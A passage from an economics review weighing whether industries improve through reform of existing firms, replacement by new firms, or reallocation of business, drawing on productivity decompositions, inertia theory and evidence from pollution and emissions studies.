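3. Whatever makes routines easy to repeat, such as training, written procedures and settled expectations, also makes them hard to alter.
4. Organizations that resist change therefore survive more often, and they come to make up most of the population.

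On this account, inertia is a by-product of success, not a sign of bad management. An airline whose crews follow the same checklist before every flight is reliable because the crews don't improvise, but this also makes it hard for the airline to change how it flies.

Hannan and Freeman add that reorganizing is dangerous. While staff unlearn old routines and work out new ones, the organization performs less reliably, as a new one does. Young organizations fail more often than old ones, which sociologists call the liability of newness, and a firm that reorganizes takes on some of that risk again. Large firms attempt such changes less often but are more likely to survive them. If few firms attempt deep change, and many fail when they try, a population of organizations changes mainly because new organizations with different designs replace the old.

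The inertia claim covers only an organization's core features, which Hannan and Freeman list as its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. Firms change other things all the time. Inertia also depends on how fast the market changes. A firm that needs five years to reorganize is inert in a market that changes every two years, but not in one that changes every twenty. By the same reasoning, replacement has the advantage only where founders can build a new organization faster than managers can rebuild an old one.

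The theory also gives a reason to be wary of replacement. If routines take years to settle, newcomers are the least reliable organizations in the industry. Where safety depends on reliability, replacing an old firm may increase danger for a time, even if the newcomer has the better design.

### Does deep change kill firms?

Inertia theory predicts that firms that change their core features will fail more often than firms that don't. William Barnett and Glenn Carroll reviewed tests of this prediction in *Modeling Internal Organizational Change* (1995) and found mixed results. They argued that many researchers had failed to separate two effects. When a weekly newspaper becomes a daily, its prospects may change because dailies do better or worse than weeklies (the content of the change) or because switching disrupts the work (the process of changing). Inertia theory is about the process, so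 a fair test would compare newspapers that became dailies with those that were always dailies, as well as with those that stayed weekly.

Newspapers provide some of the best support for the theory. Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and Barnett (1993) followed 1,011 Finnish newspapers that operated between 1771 and 1963. A newspaper's risk of closing rose right after it changed its content or how often it appeared, then fell over time. Change harmed older newspapers more than younger ones, as one would expect if routines become more rigid with age.

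Heather Haveman (1992) got a different result for savings and loan associations in California after new technology and deregulation had disrupted their old business. Change could improve an association's finances and its chances of survival if it built on what the association already knew how to do. This doesn't flatly contradict Hannan and Freeman, since standing still is also dangerous when conditions change, but it means we can't assume that deep change is a mistake for the firm that attempts it.

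Causes are hard to establish from these studies. Struggling firms are the most likely to try something drastic, so when one changes and then fails, researchers may blame the change for a failure that earlier problems caused. The bias can also make change look better than it is, if only well-managed firms have the confidence to attempt a large one.

Even clear confirmation of the theory would not prove that industries change mainly by replacement. Suppose 4 in 100 firms fail in an ordinary year, and 8 in 100 fail in a year when they overhaul their core features. The overhaul doubles the risk of failure, as the theory predicts, but 92 in 100 firms survive it in their new form. The economists' decompositions are still needed to measure how much of an industry's improvement came from such firms.

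### Creative destruction and new plants

Joseph Schumpeter coined the term "creative destruction" in 1942 for the way new products and new methods of production keep destroying the old ones. Economists later built formal models of the idea, and Foster and colleagues review several of them. In a 1992 model by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, inventors do research in the hope of earning monopoly profits, which last until the next invention makes theirs obsolete. Growth in this model can be too slow, because inventors don't capture all the benefits of their work, or too fast, because they ignore the losses they inflict on the firms they displace.

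In other models, only new plants can use new technology. Suppose the best available technology improves by 2 points a year, and each plant keeps the technology it opened with. Plants last 20 years, and every year the oldest twentieth of the industry's capacity closes and new plants replace it. Each new plant scores 40 points higher than the one it replaces, so the industry average rises by a twentieth of 40, or 2 points a year, even though no plant improves.

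Now suppose the government props up old plants so that they last 40 years. The average plant is then about 20 years old instead of 10, and the industry trails the best technology by 40 points instead of 20. It eventually grows by 2 points a year again, but from a lower level. This is the economic argument against protecting incumbents. Ending the protection hurts the owners of the outdated plants and the workers who lose their jobs.

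Foster and colleagues mention that the manager or the organizational structure, rather than the machinery, may age, which would make these models closely related to inertia theory. They also cite evidence that fits this idea. Factories that are highly productive or unproductive for their industry tend to stay that way. Factories that have adopted advanced technologies are more productive than others, but adopting them is only weakly related to productivity growth. So advanced equipment may be more a result of high productivity than a cause of it.

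But the youngest plants in American manufacturing were not the most productive, which they should have been if new plants have the best technology. In 1987, factories up to five years old produced 4 percent more per hour than surviving factories had in 1977, while factories five to ten years old produced 16 percent more. The younger factories were also behind in multifactor productivity, but by less, at 7 against 10 percent. Foster and colleagues conclude that selection and learning outweigh any advantage from newer technology, because weak newcomers close early and those that stay open improve.

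### Longer windows give newcomers more credit

The strongest numbers for replacement come from studies that cover long periods, partly because more business shifts from closing plants to new ones in ten years than in one. The productivity gap between the two groups also widens. In the American studies that Foster and colleagues reviewed, new plants' labor productivity was 3 percent higher than that of closed plants over one year and 42 percent higher over ten. The ten-year comparison sets new plants at the end of the decade against closed plants at its start, so the gap includes a decade of general progress as well as any advantage the new plants had.

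The measured contribution of net entry depends on the length of the window, even for the same plants over the same decade. In American manufacturing from 1977 to 1987, net entry contributed about 2.7 points of multifactor productivity growth when the FHK formula is applied once to the whole decade, but about 1.7 points when it is applied to each half and the results are added. The gap arises because a longer window counts more of a new plant's improvement as entry. If a factory opened in 1980 and improved until 1987, the single window counts everything it achieved by 1987 as entry, while the two shorter windows treat it as a survivor after 1982 and count its later progress as within-plant change.

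The share of productivity growth attributed to net entry can depend heavily on the period over which it is measured. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2019) models an economy that resembles the American one and grows at a steady 2 percent a year. When only the measurement period changes, net entry accounts for 25 percent of the same economy's productivity growth over five years, 41 percent over ten and 54 percent over fifteen.

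Advocates of replacement can answer that waiting is right because newcomers need time to grow. That is reasonable, but net entry's contribution needs a benchmark. If opening and closing had nothing to do with productivity, net entry would still account for a share of productivity growth roughly in proportion to the output that moved from exiters to entrants. Exiters produced 22 percent of output in 1977 and entrants produced 21 percent in 1987, while net entry accounted for about 25 percent of multifactor productivity growth over the decade. Foster and colleagues emphasize that this contribution is disproportionate, but it exceeds the benchmark by only 3 or 4 percentage points. The excess is somewhat larger for labor productivity.

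Some of the newcomers' contribution appears to come from what they learned after opening. Foster and colleagues followed factories that opened between 1972 and 1977. In 1977, those that would close within the next ten years produced about 17 percent less per hour worked than established factories, while those that would survive produced about 6 percent less. By 1987, the survivors were less than 2 percent behind. In multifactor productivity, they went from slightly below the established factories to slightly above them.

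These newcomers therefore started with no better practice than the incumbents. Many were bad and soon closed, and the rest improved after they opened. An economist who measures the change from 1972 to 1987 will credit all of that improvement to entry, although most people would call it reform if they saw it happen inside a factory.

According to inertia theory, organizations become more rigid as they age. If so, a young firm can learn things that an old one can't, and that learning would not have happened without the new firm. The evidence from the Finnish newspapers somewhat supports this. The factory figures show that newcomers learned faster than established factories, but this doesn't settle the question, because the newcomers may just have had more to learn.

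### Repair shops

Most of this research covers manufacturing, but the most dramatic results come from services. Foster and colleagues chose automobile repair because its technology was changing quickly. The share of cars with electronic transmissions rose from 20 percent in 1990 to 80 percent in 1995, according to a trade journal, and mechanics needed new equipment to diagnose faults. The economists linked the Census Bureau's records of individual shops for 1987 and 1992 and measured output per worker, weighting shops by employment.

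Output per worker rose by 2.43 percent over the five years. Under the FHK formula, net entry contributed 2.73 points and the surviving shops subtracted 0.30. The averaged formula gives nearly the same result, with 2.66 points from net entry and −0.23 from survivors. In an accounting sense, replacement was responsible for more than the whole improvement.

About 95 percent of the shops had fewer than ten employees, and turnover in the industry was very high. New shops accounted for three-quarters of the jobs added over the five years, and closures for almost two-thirds of the jobs lost. The economists were surprised enough to check with a publisher of trade magazines, which reported that about 10 percent of the businesses on its mailing list disappeared every year.

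In 1992 the new shops' output per worker was about 7 percent lower than that of the shops that had been open throughout. But the shops that closed had been 16 percent less productive than the survivors in 1987, so replacing them with the new shops still raised the industry's average productivity. If the survivors could have taken on all the business without becoming less productive, the average would have risen more without any new shops.

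These figures support only tentative conclusions. Foster and colleagues call them exploratory, since few researchers had used the data before. The official statistics put the industry's productivity growth at about 4.9 percent, twice the census figure. The period also included a downturn, and in manufacturing, net entry accounts for a larger share of growth during downturns. Finally, the industry is an especially favorable setting for replacement, because its shops are tiny and cheap to open and close.

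An unproductive repair shop closes because it can't cover its costs, but a dirty or dangerous firm may cover its costs easily. The closures that raised productivity here would therefore have made the industry cleaner or safer only if the least productive shops were also the dirtiest or most dangerous.

### Stores and the firms that own them

Retailing shows a similar result on a much larger scale. In *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) used data on individual stores to study a period when American retailers restructured massively and adopted new technology. They found that virtually all of the sector's growth in labor productivity came from more productive new stores displacing much less productive ones that closed.

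In Britain the effect seems to have been smaller. *Firm Turnover and Productivity Growth in the Canadian Retail Trade Sector* cites a 2003 study by Haskel and Khawaja, in which the entry and exit of stores accounted for about 50 percent of retail productivity growth between 1997 and 2001. Some of the difference may come from the length of the period studied, since the British study covers four years and the American one about ten.

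These studies count stores rather than firms. A large part of the American gain came from national chains opening new branches while independent shops closed. A chain that opens another branch is an incumbent expanding. If the studies had counted firms, the new branch would have shown up as reallocation toward the chain, or as within-firm change if it outperformed the chain's older branches. The independent shops that closed would still have counted as exits.

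The retail results therefore suggest that better practice reached customers through new sites, and that old sites seldom caught up. They don't show that old firms were unable to adopt better practice, since many of the new sites belonged to old firms. This is compatible with inertia theory, which implies that a firm whose routines are easy to reproduce has trouble changing them but should be very good at copying them to new sites.

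Outside retailing, the difference between sites and firms may matter less. Asturias and colleagues, who have to treat each factory as a firm, cite American records showing that firms less than four years old created 76 percent of new establishments between 1980 and 2000. That figure measures the number of establishments rather than their output, so a new superstore counts the same as a new one-person workshop.

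### Fast growth in Chile and Korea

If better practice has to come from new firms, their contribution should be largest when an economy is improving quickly. Asturias and colleagues tested this with factory records from Chile and South Korea. They count growth as fast if GDP per person of working age rises by at least 4 percent a year. Both countries grew fast in the 1990s and more slowly later, so the economists could compare fast and slow periods within each country. They covered factories with at least about ten workers, measured multifactor productivity, and applied the FHK formula within narrow industries.

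| Country and period | GDP growth per working-age person (% a year) | Manufacturing productivity growth (% a year) | Share from net entry (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1995–1998 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 50.4 |
| Chile, 2001–2006 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 22.8 |
| Korea, 1992–1997 | 6.1 | 3.6 | 48.0 |
| Korea, 2001–2006 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 37.3 |
| Korea, 2009–2014 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 25.1 |

They then added comparable results from earlier studies of countries including Japan, Portugal, Britain, the United States and China. In nine episodes of slow growth, net entry accounted for 12 to 35 percent of productivity growth, averaging 22 percent. In seven episodes of fast growth, it accounted for 37 to 58 percent, averaging 47 percent.

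Chilean entrants contributed more to productivity growth in the fast period because their productivity was further above the industry's earlier average. Their share of output was smaller than in the slow period, at 24 against 36 percent. FHK tends to overstate newcomers' contribution in a boom, but Asturias and colleagues found the same pattern with the Griliches and Regev and the Melitz and Polanec formulas.

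The Chilean boom is the least certain of the five cases. Its growth barely qualifies as fast, and the data cover three years of it. The economists measured the share of net entry at 35.5 percent, then multiplied it by 1.42, a factor from their own model, to make it comparable with the five-year figures. All seven episodes of fast growth come from three countries, Chile, China and Korea. These countries were catching up with richer ones, so their new factories could start with methods already proven elsewhere. A new firm in an industry already at the technological frontier has less to copy.

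Existing factories also contributed more when productivity grew quickly. In Korea, net entry added about 9 points to manufacturing productivity from 1992 to 1997 and about 2 points from 2009 to 2014. Factories that stayed open added about 10 points in the first period and 6 in the second. Net entry accounts for more of the difference between the two periods, but factories that stayed open still contributed slightly more than half of the growth in the first.

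The pattern also doesn't establish whether new firms caused the growth. In the model that Asturias and colleagues built to explain it, potential founders pay a fee to find out how efficient their firm would be, and the least efficient firms close. The modeled economy starts with income 15 percent below the American level because starting a firm costs too much. When a reform removes the excess cost, more potential founders pay the fee, competition gets tougher, and only the more efficient firms survive. GDP growth rises from 2 to 4.6 percent a year for five years, and net entry accounts for 60 percent of productivity growth.

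They get almost identical results from a different reform, which lets new firms use better technology. In this case, better technology leads more founders to enter, rather than the reverse, because it makes firms more valuable. The number of people who consider founding a firm would distinguish the two explanations, since it rises more when entry becomes cheaper, but hardly anyone records businesses that people considered and never opened.

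In Asturias and colleagues' model, a reform that makes it cheaper for firms to stay in business raises GDP growth for a while, but productivity falls because weak firms that would have closed stay open and other weak firms join them. They found no episode like this in the data. In the model, at least, making room for new firms raises an industry's productivity only if the worst firms leave.

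## The case for reforming existing firms

A dirty factory can stay profitable for decades because most of the harm from its smoke falls on people who neither own it nor buy from it. Dangerous firms are in a similar position when their accidents hurt outsiders. Pollution is therefore the closest thing to safety that economists have measured plant by plant across whole industries, and it also provides the best evidence for reforming existing firms.

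Firms can usually cut pollution without changing the core features that Hannan and Freeman thought so hard to change. A cement maker that fits a filter to its chimney keeps the same goals, chain of command and customers. If a government makes polluting expensive enough, owners will often find it cheaper to re-equip than to close, and the industry can become much cleaner within a couple of decades without needing new firms.

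### Scale, composition and technique

To test this argument, economists first have to separate cleaner production from a shift toward cleaner goods. They write a country's manufacturing pollution as

Pollution = V × (θ₁z₁ + θ₂z₂ + … + θₙzₙ)

where V is total output, θᵢ is industry i's share of that output and zᵢ is its emissions intensity. A change in V is the scale effect, a change in the shares is the composition effect, and a change in the intensities is the technique effect.

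Suppose a country makes only cement and furniture:

| Industry | Output, before | Pollution per unit, before | Output, after | Pollution per unit, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement | 50 | 8 | 48 | 4 |
| Furniture | 50 | 2 | 72 | 1 |

Pollution falls from 500 to 264. Output growth of 20 percent would alone have raised it to 600. The shift from cement to furniture lowers that to 528, and halving the pollution intensity of both industries lowers it to 264. Technique therefore accounts for 264 of the 336-unit reduction from 600.

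For a long time, economists could calculate only the effects of scale and composition, and they attributed the rest of the change in emissions to technique. They usually had emissions intensities for a single year, 1987, and applied them to later output. Levinson (2014), in *A Direct Estimate of the Technique Effect*, illustrates the method with sulfur dioxide from American factories. Between 1990 and 2008, output rose by 35 percent. If every industry had kept its old intensity, emissions would have risen by 23 percent, so the changing mix of industries explains only about 12 percent of the drop in emissions per dollar of output. The method attributes the other 88 percent to technique, so that share also includes any error in the 1987 figures.

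Levinson had inventories of emissions from more than 400 industries for six years between 1990 and 2008, so he could measure technique directly. He held the mix of industries fixed and calculated how far pollution would have fallen from the change in intensities alone:

Index = Σ zᵢ,₂₀₀₈ vᵢ / Σ zᵢ,₁₉₉₀ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is industry i's output. Levinson calculated the index once with each industry's 1990 output and once with its 2008 output, because the choice of mix somewhat affects the result. For sulfur dioxide, the index is 0.317 with the 1990 mix and 0.286 with the 2008 mix, so technique alone cut emissions per dollar by 68 or 71 percent, compared with an actual drop of 74 percent.

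| Pollutant | Fall in emissions (%) | Fall per dollar of output (%) | Technique's share of the fall per dollar, 1990 mix (%) | Technique's share, 2008 mix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide | 65 | 74 | 92 | 96 |
| Carbon monoxide | 65 | 74 | 93 | 97 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 52 | 64 | 90 | 97 |
| Particles under 10 microns | 64 | 73 | 94 | 97 |
| Particles under 2.5 microns | 52 | 64 | 91 | 95 |
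| Volatile organic compounds | 69 | 77 | 95 | 102 |

Technique's share exceeds 100 percent for volatile organic compounds because American manufacturing moved toward industries that emitted a lot of them in 1990, such as semiconductors. Without cleaner methods, emissions of these compounds would have grown faster than output.

For every pollutant, the estimated effect of technique is slightly larger when calculated with the 2008 mix of industries. The industries that cleaned up most were therefore gaining share, on average. This counts against the view that the United States became cleaner by driving its dirty industries away.

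### Why the factories became cleaner

Even an industry as narrow as steelmaking sells both cleaner and dirtier goods, and a shift toward the cleaner ones can look like better technique. Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, reduced this problem by using Census Bureau records on 1,440 products instead of 455 industries. Steel mills account for 24 of the products, including wire and cold-rolled sheet. Emissions of the most common air pollutants fell by 60 percent between 1990 and 2008, and nearly all of the fall came from lower emissions per unit of the same products. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell by almost half, but they would have risen by 20 to 30 percent if emissions per unit of each product had stayed at 1990 levels. Grouping the data by industry instead of by product gave practically the same answer.

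Shapiro and Walker then built a model to find the cause. Firms in the model differ in productivity, pay a tax on every ton they emit, and decide how much labor to move from production to reducing pollution. Real factories don't pay such a tax on nitrogen oxides, but the model uses it to represent the combined burden of hundreds of overlapping rules. The economists calculated that the tax would have had to more than double between 1990 and 2008 for firms to behave as they did.

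They then used the model to let one cause follow its historical path while holding the others at their 1990 levels. When only regulation changes, the model reproduces most of the fall in nitrogen oxides by 2008. When only foreign competition changes, emissions end up about 5 percent lower, and when only American productivity and export costs change, they end up almost where they began. Productivity plays a surprisingly small role because, although more productive plants emit less per unit of output, they also need fewer workers and materials for each product, which frees them for more production, there or elsewhere.

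The finding about regulation is less independent of the pollution figures than it may appear. In the model, the change in the implicit tax is

change in tax = (change in the number of entering firms × change in wages) ÷ change in emissions

so if emissions halve while entry and wages stay the same, the tax has doubled by definition. Other influences that lower emissions could therefore pass for regulation. Shapiro and Walker do have outside support. Federal and state governments greatly expanded their rules on nitrogen oxides in these years, with new permit-trading programs in Los Angeles, New England and the eastern states, and stricter controls wherever the air violated ozone standards. The model was also capable of giving trade some of the credit. Doubling foreign competitiveness in a sector lowers the sector's emissions intensity by 7 or 8 percentage points in most cases, which is a real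 effect but too small to explain the clean-up.

The model also doesn't establish that pollution fell because existing firms became cleaner. Firms in the model can enter, close and lose business, and Shapiro and Walker attribute all the effects of a higher tax to regulation, including those that come from these changes.

### What technique can hide

In the example above, cement's intensity fell from 8 to 4. Suppose the 8 was the average of two plants of equal size, one at 12 and the other at 4. If the dirtier plant closes and the cleaner one takes over its business, the industry's intensity falls to 4, just as it would if both plants had halved their emissions. The technique effect is the same in both cases, even though neither plant improved in the first.

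Levinson acknowledges that his measure of technique includes what he calls "dirtiest-plant culling", and he thinks there are good arguments both for and against counting it that way. He also reports a reader's suggestion that the growing industries cleaned up most because American rules are often strictest for new sources of pollution, and growing industries have the most new plants. If that is right, part of the technique effect came from new plants, which is evidence for replacement. Classifying by product instead of industry doesn't solve this problem, because two plants that make the same steel wire can differ greatly in how much they pollute.

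The 90 percent figure therefore rules out a shift toward cleaner goods as the main explanation, but it doesn't show whether firms reformed or were replaced. Canada's air standards worked mostly by reforming plants for one pollutant and mostly by shifting or removing production for another, so it is risky to guess which channel matters most.

Holladay and LaPLue measured the channels for American factories. For volatile organic compounds, nearly two-thirds of the fall in intensity came from factories that became cleaner. The result broadly holds for fine dust and sulfur dioxide, though the sizes differ. For discharges to water, reallocation mattered more. If their split also applies to Levinson's figures, factories that became cleaner account for a little over 60 percent of the fall in volatile organic compounds per dollar of manufacturing output. That is well short of 90 percent, but still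 more than all the other channels together. Reform's share could be higher if measured by firm rather than by factory, since some of the reallocation may be between factories with the same owner.

### Two studies from Finland

Finland has unusually good records for this purpose, because factories and power stations covered by the European Union's Emissions Trading System must report their greenhouse gas emissions. The system caps total emissions and lets firms trade permits. *The Role of Firm Dynamics in the Green Transition* (Kuosmanen and Maczulskij, 2023) linked these reports to the accounts of 602 manufacturing firms that produced about 99 percent of the sector's emissions. *Micro-level structural change decomposition of carbon productivity* (Kuosmanen, Kuosmanen and Maczulskij, 2025) did the same for 87 electricity producers.

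Both teams measured carbon productivity, which is value added per ton of greenhouse gases. It is the inverse of emissions intensity, so higher is better. They extended the Olley-Pakes formula to separate the contributions of firms that stayed in the same line of business, firms that switched to another, net entry, and an allocation term for how emissions are spread across firms. The figures below are average percentage changes per year. The first column shows the growth of continuing firms' average carbon productivity, and the next three show the other contributions to the total.

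| Industry and period | Continuing firms | Switching | Net entry | Allocation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing, 2000–2006 | +7.8 | −0.2 | −2.9 | −7.6 | −2.8 |
| Manufacturing, 2007–2012 | +12.2 | −1.1 | −3.1 | −6.9 | +1.0 |
| Manufacturing, 2013–2019 | +24.4 | +0.1 | −8.6 | −12.2 | +3.8 |
| Electricity, 2000–2006 | +16.1 | −10.6 | −9.6 | +13.1 | +9.0 |
| Electricity, 2007–2012 | −12.3 | +10.1 | +0.2 | +9.9 | +7.9 |
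| Electricity, 2013–2019 | +3.1 | −8.1 | −2.8 | +13.9 | +6.0 |

In manufacturing, the result appears to favor reform. Continuing firms improved in every period, and increasingly quickly, while net entry and allocation held the sector back. Kuosmanen and Maczulskij conclude that continuing firms were the main driver of growth in carbon productivity.

But over the whole period, the sector's value added per ton of emissions fell, from about 880 euros in 2000 to about 770 in 2019, because the average firm's value added fell by 42 percent and its emissions by only 35 percent. Over the same years, the average score of continuing firms rose from about 20,000 euros per ton to about 112,000. These figures can both be correct because the formula takes a simple average, in which a firm that emits almost nothing counts as much as a steelworks.

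Two imaginary firms show how much this can matter. Each has a value added of 1 million euros. The first emits 1,000 tons and the second emits 1 ton, so their carbon productivity is 1,000 and 1 million euros per ton. If the second firm halves its emissions, its carbon productivity doubles and the simple average nearly doubles. The two firms' joint carbon productivity barely changes, because half a ton is a tiny fraction of their total emissions. The formula therefore shows an improvement of about 100 percent by continuing firms and a loss of about 100 percent from allocation, even though no business has moved to the dirtier firm.

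The large positive and negative numbers for Finnish manufacturing may partly reflect this kind of cancellation. A few firms with high value added and very low emissions shift the averages a great deal. If Kuosmanen and colleagues had instead weighted firms by output and measured emissions per euro, the second firm's half ton would have had little effect. They point out that the two approaches generally give different decompositions, and leave the second for future work.

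Net entry was negative because the firms that left after 2013 had been exceptionally clean, at about 132,000 euros per ton when continuing firms averaged 45,000, and not because newcomers were dirty. In 2019 entrants averaged about 125,000 euros per ton, above the 112,000 of the firms that had stayed in the same business. Newcomers scored well below continuing firms only in the middle period.

The electricity study is stronger evidence for moving business between firms than for reforming them. Carbon productivity nearly tripled, from about 38 to 111 euros per ton. Allocation made a large positive contribution in all three periods, while productivity at continuing firms fell sharply in the second. Kuosmanen and colleagues credit permit trading, which gives firms that earn little per ton a reason to sell permits to firms that earn more, but they didn't test this explanation. The simple average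 also understates improvement at the biggest emitters, so some of the gain may come from reform at large power companies.

A larger gap in the economists' evidence on entry is that it excludes producers with no emissions, such as wind farms, because calculating their carbon productivity would require dividing by zero. The number of Finnish firms producing hydroelectric or wind power rose from 43 to 239 between 2000 and 2020, and all of that growth came from wind. The study's disappointing results for new firms therefore leave out the cleanest entrants in this industry.

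Exit is also hard to interpret. Power companies that left had more revenue and more cash relative to short-term debts than those that stayed, so Kuosmanen and colleagues suspect that larger companies bought most of them. If so, clean plants changed owners instead of closing, and some of the improvement at continuing firms came from acquiring them. Kuosmanen and colleagues detected no link between firms' emissions and which firms entered or left. They conclude that climate policy had not been strong enough to drive out dirty firms or attract clean ones, and they recommend policies to encourage creative destruction.

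### Inferring innovation from jobs

Some of the best productivity evidence for incumbents comes from a method that doesn't use measured firm-level productivity. *How Destructive Is Innovation?* (Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, 2019) uses employment records for American private nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013 to estimate how much growth came from firms improving their own products, from firms taking over a competitor's product with a better version, and from entirely new products.

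Nobody records these events for a whole economy, so the economists inferred them from the jobs that firms gained and lost. Suppose a firm has 50 workers on each of two products. If a rival takes over one of the products, the firm loses half its jobs at once and the rival gains a similar number. If the firm instead makes one of its products slightly better, it may hire a few more people. Many firms should therefore have large job gains or losses if growth comes mainly from creative destruction, while small changes should be more common if firms mostly improve what they already make.

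The American records had fewer extreme changes than a model dominated by creative destruction would produce. Firms less than five years old also employed a modest share of workers, which limits how much of the growth they could have caused. Garcia-Macia and colleagues concluded that most growth came from incumbents and most came from better versions of existing products. They also found that incumbents' improvements to their own products mattered more than creative destruction.

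This answers one objection to the decompositions in the previous sections, since the economists don't have to choose a reference level for entrants. But their conclusion depends on the assumption that jobs follow the quality of a firm's products. If a firm that loses a product is slow to lay off its workers, creative destruction will look like a less disruptive kind of change. The age limit also matters, because a firm that opens with a radically better method and spends ten years spreading it counts as an entrant for only the first five. And an incumbent that takes business from another incumbent adds to the incumbents' total, even though the loser hasn't reformed.

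The result weakens the strongest claim for replacement, that growth must come from new firms because old ones cannot adopt better methods. It also fits Baily and colleagues' figures for 1982 to 1987, when most of the growth came from improvements at surviving plants.

### Where the pollution went

A factory can look cleaner because it sends its waste elsewhere, as the American factories did when they sent more of it to public treatment plants. How much the river benefits depends on what those plants remove. A plant designed for household sewage may remove little of an unusual industrial chemical, while a well-equipped one may remove more than the factory ever did. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to trace the waste to where it ends up.

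Moving polluting production abroad is a more serious possibility, and economists have looked for such "pollution havens" since the 1970s. *Globalization and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Brunel and Levinson, 2021) reviews the research and finds it mixed. One study found that American states with weaker environmental policies attract more foreign investment. Another found no increase in Europe's net imports of cement and steel as a result of its emissions trading. Environmental rules seem to influence where industries locate, but less than technology or the supply of labor and capital.

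Several facts count against large-scale offshoring as the explanation for the American clean-up. The mix of industries changed too little to explain much of the fall in pollution, and the industries that cleaned up most were growing. In earlier work that the review quotes, Levinson found that imports shifted toward cleaner goods faster than domestic production did, even among imports from developing countries. If the United States had been sending its dirty industries abroad and buying back their products, imports should have shifted toward dirtier goods.

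These comparisons would miss a subtler kind of displacement. Suppose a pump manufacturer closes its foundry, imports metal castings and goes on assembling pumps. It stays in the same industry with similar sales, but no longer produces the foundry's emissions. The technique effect includes this change, and a study of individual plants would count it as improvement within the plant. Holladay's evidence that import competition closed some of the smallest and dirtiest American plants raises a similar doubt, because those closures also lower their industries' emissions intensity. No one has shown that such cases are common enough to explain a two-thirds fall in emissions, but the industry totals can't rule out a smaller contribution.

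### Prices and estimated emissions

Economists usually measure emissions intensity per dollar of output, so a factory that raises its prices looks cleaner even if its methods haven't changed. They correct for inflation with an industry-wide price index, but this removes only the average price rise, not any increase above the average at a single factory.

Rodrigue and colleagues found that this problem was severe in China. By the usual measure, manufacturing output rose by almost 150 percent between 2000 and 2005 while its sulfur dioxide emissions rose by only about 75 percent, which looks like a large improvement in technique. After accounting for changing markups, they found that emissions had grown roughly in step with production. The usual method had overstated the effect of change within firms and understated the effect of reallocation.

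They extend the criticism to research that, like Shapiro and Walker's model, assumes constant markups. If neither markups nor technology can change much in a model, almost nothing but regulation can explain a fall in intensity. The criticism is probably weaker for American factories, because their total emissions fell by more than half while output grew, and a higher markup can't lower the number of tons emitted. It could still distort the split between improvement within plants and the movement of business among them.

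Levinson checked whether better and more expensive products might explain the fall in American pollution per dollar. A factory that makes better goods may buy more expensive parts, so he repeated the calculation with value added in place of sales. Technique's share then ranges from 81 to 100 percent, depending on the pollutant and the mix of industries held fixed. His price indexes may understate technique's share. The index for computers fell steeply because computers got better, which inflates the measured growth of a relatively clean industry and makes composition look more important.

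The emissions figures are partly estimates. State agencies often multiply a factory's fuel use by a standard factor instead of measuring its emissions directly, and engineers revise the factors over time. Levinson argues that these revisions would distort the split between technique and composition only if they were systematically larger for growing industries. The revisions could still make factories in general look cleaner than they are. This problem was smaller for nitrogen oxides by 2008, when just over half of manufacturers' reported emissions were based on continuous monitoring or other direct measurements, according to Shapiro and Walker.

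### What happened to greenhouse gases

Greenhouse gases are a test of whether existing firms clean up voluntarily. Brunel and Levinson found that greenhouse gas emissions from American manufacturing had fallen by only 12 percent since 1990, although the two had expected the same pattern as for soot and sulfur. The federal government had regulated those local pollutants since the 1970s, but as of early 2021 it had not limited manufacturers' greenhouse gases.

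Many industries, including oil refining, cement and metals, emit both carbon dioxide and regulated pollutants. The same managers, foreign competitors and advances in general technology affected both. If modernization were enough to make factories clean, both should have fallen a lot. In Shapiro and Walker's model, the implicit tax on carbon dioxide barely changed between 1990 and 2008, while the taxes on regulated pollutants at least doubled. The model infers these taxes largely from emissions, so this result restates the contrast in emissions and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

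The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because carbon dioxide is harder to remove than sulfur dioxide or particles. A factory can reduce sulfur dioxide by switching to low-sulfur coal, and it can trap particles at the top of the chimney. To emit less carbon dioxide, it generally has to use less energy, change its fuel or produce less. Equipment that captures local pollutants may raise greenhouse gas emissions, since it needs power to run. A federal limit on carbon dioxide as strict as those on sulfur might therefore have achieved less, or cost more.

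Existing factories improved most where they could add equipment or switch fuels without redesigning production. Reform may be much harder when the harm comes from a firm's basic technology, one of the core features that Hannan and Freeman expected firms to change slowly.

Even so, greenhouse gas emissions fell somewhat while manufacturing output grew. The mix of industries had hardly changed, so emissions per dollar of output must have fallen within industries. Brunel and Levinson suggest that state policies or energy prices may be responsible. A firm that pays for its own fuel has a reason to burn less of it, even if its emissions are unregulated.

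## The case for moving business to better firms

An industry can improve even if no firm in it changes its methods and no new firm opens. Customers can switch to better suppliers, investors can fund those suppliers' expansion, and workers can leave weak employers for strong ones. Advocates of this approach need to show only that firms differ and that business can move between them, not that a badly run company can reform itself or that a start-up would do better.

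Productivity differs a lot between firms. Brown, Dinlersoz and Earle (2016), in *Does Higher Productivity Dispersion Imply Greater Misallocation?*, cite an estimate that in a typical American manufacturing industry, labor productivity at the 75th percentile is nearly double that at the 25th, and total factor productivity is about 50 percent higher. If workers who moved from a weak plant to a strong one became as productive as their new colleagues, their output would almost double without any new technology. They may add less, since Nishida and colleagues showed that an extra worker's contribution can be well below the plant's average.

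Moving business to better firms also can't make the industry average better than the best firm. In an industry whose three firms have emissions intensities of 5, 9 and 12, buyers can lower the average to 5 at most, by giving all their business to the cleanest firm. That firm would then have a monopoly, which causes other problems. Moving business therefore produces a one-time gain unless some firms keep improving.

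### Telephone equipment after deregulation

The best-known example is the American telephone industry. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T had a monopoly on telephone service and required customers to use equipment it supplied, almost all of which came from its subsidiary, Western Electric. *Production Functions and Productivity* (Scott 2017) describes how this arrangement ended. Federal regulators began to let customers connect other companies' devices to the network, and many manufacturers entered the business in the late 1960s and 1970s. But AT&T itself kept buying mainly from Western Electric until its breakup in January 1984. The seven regional telephone companies created by the breakup had no ties to Western Electric and were not allowed to make their own equipment, and Western Electric's market share fell sharply.

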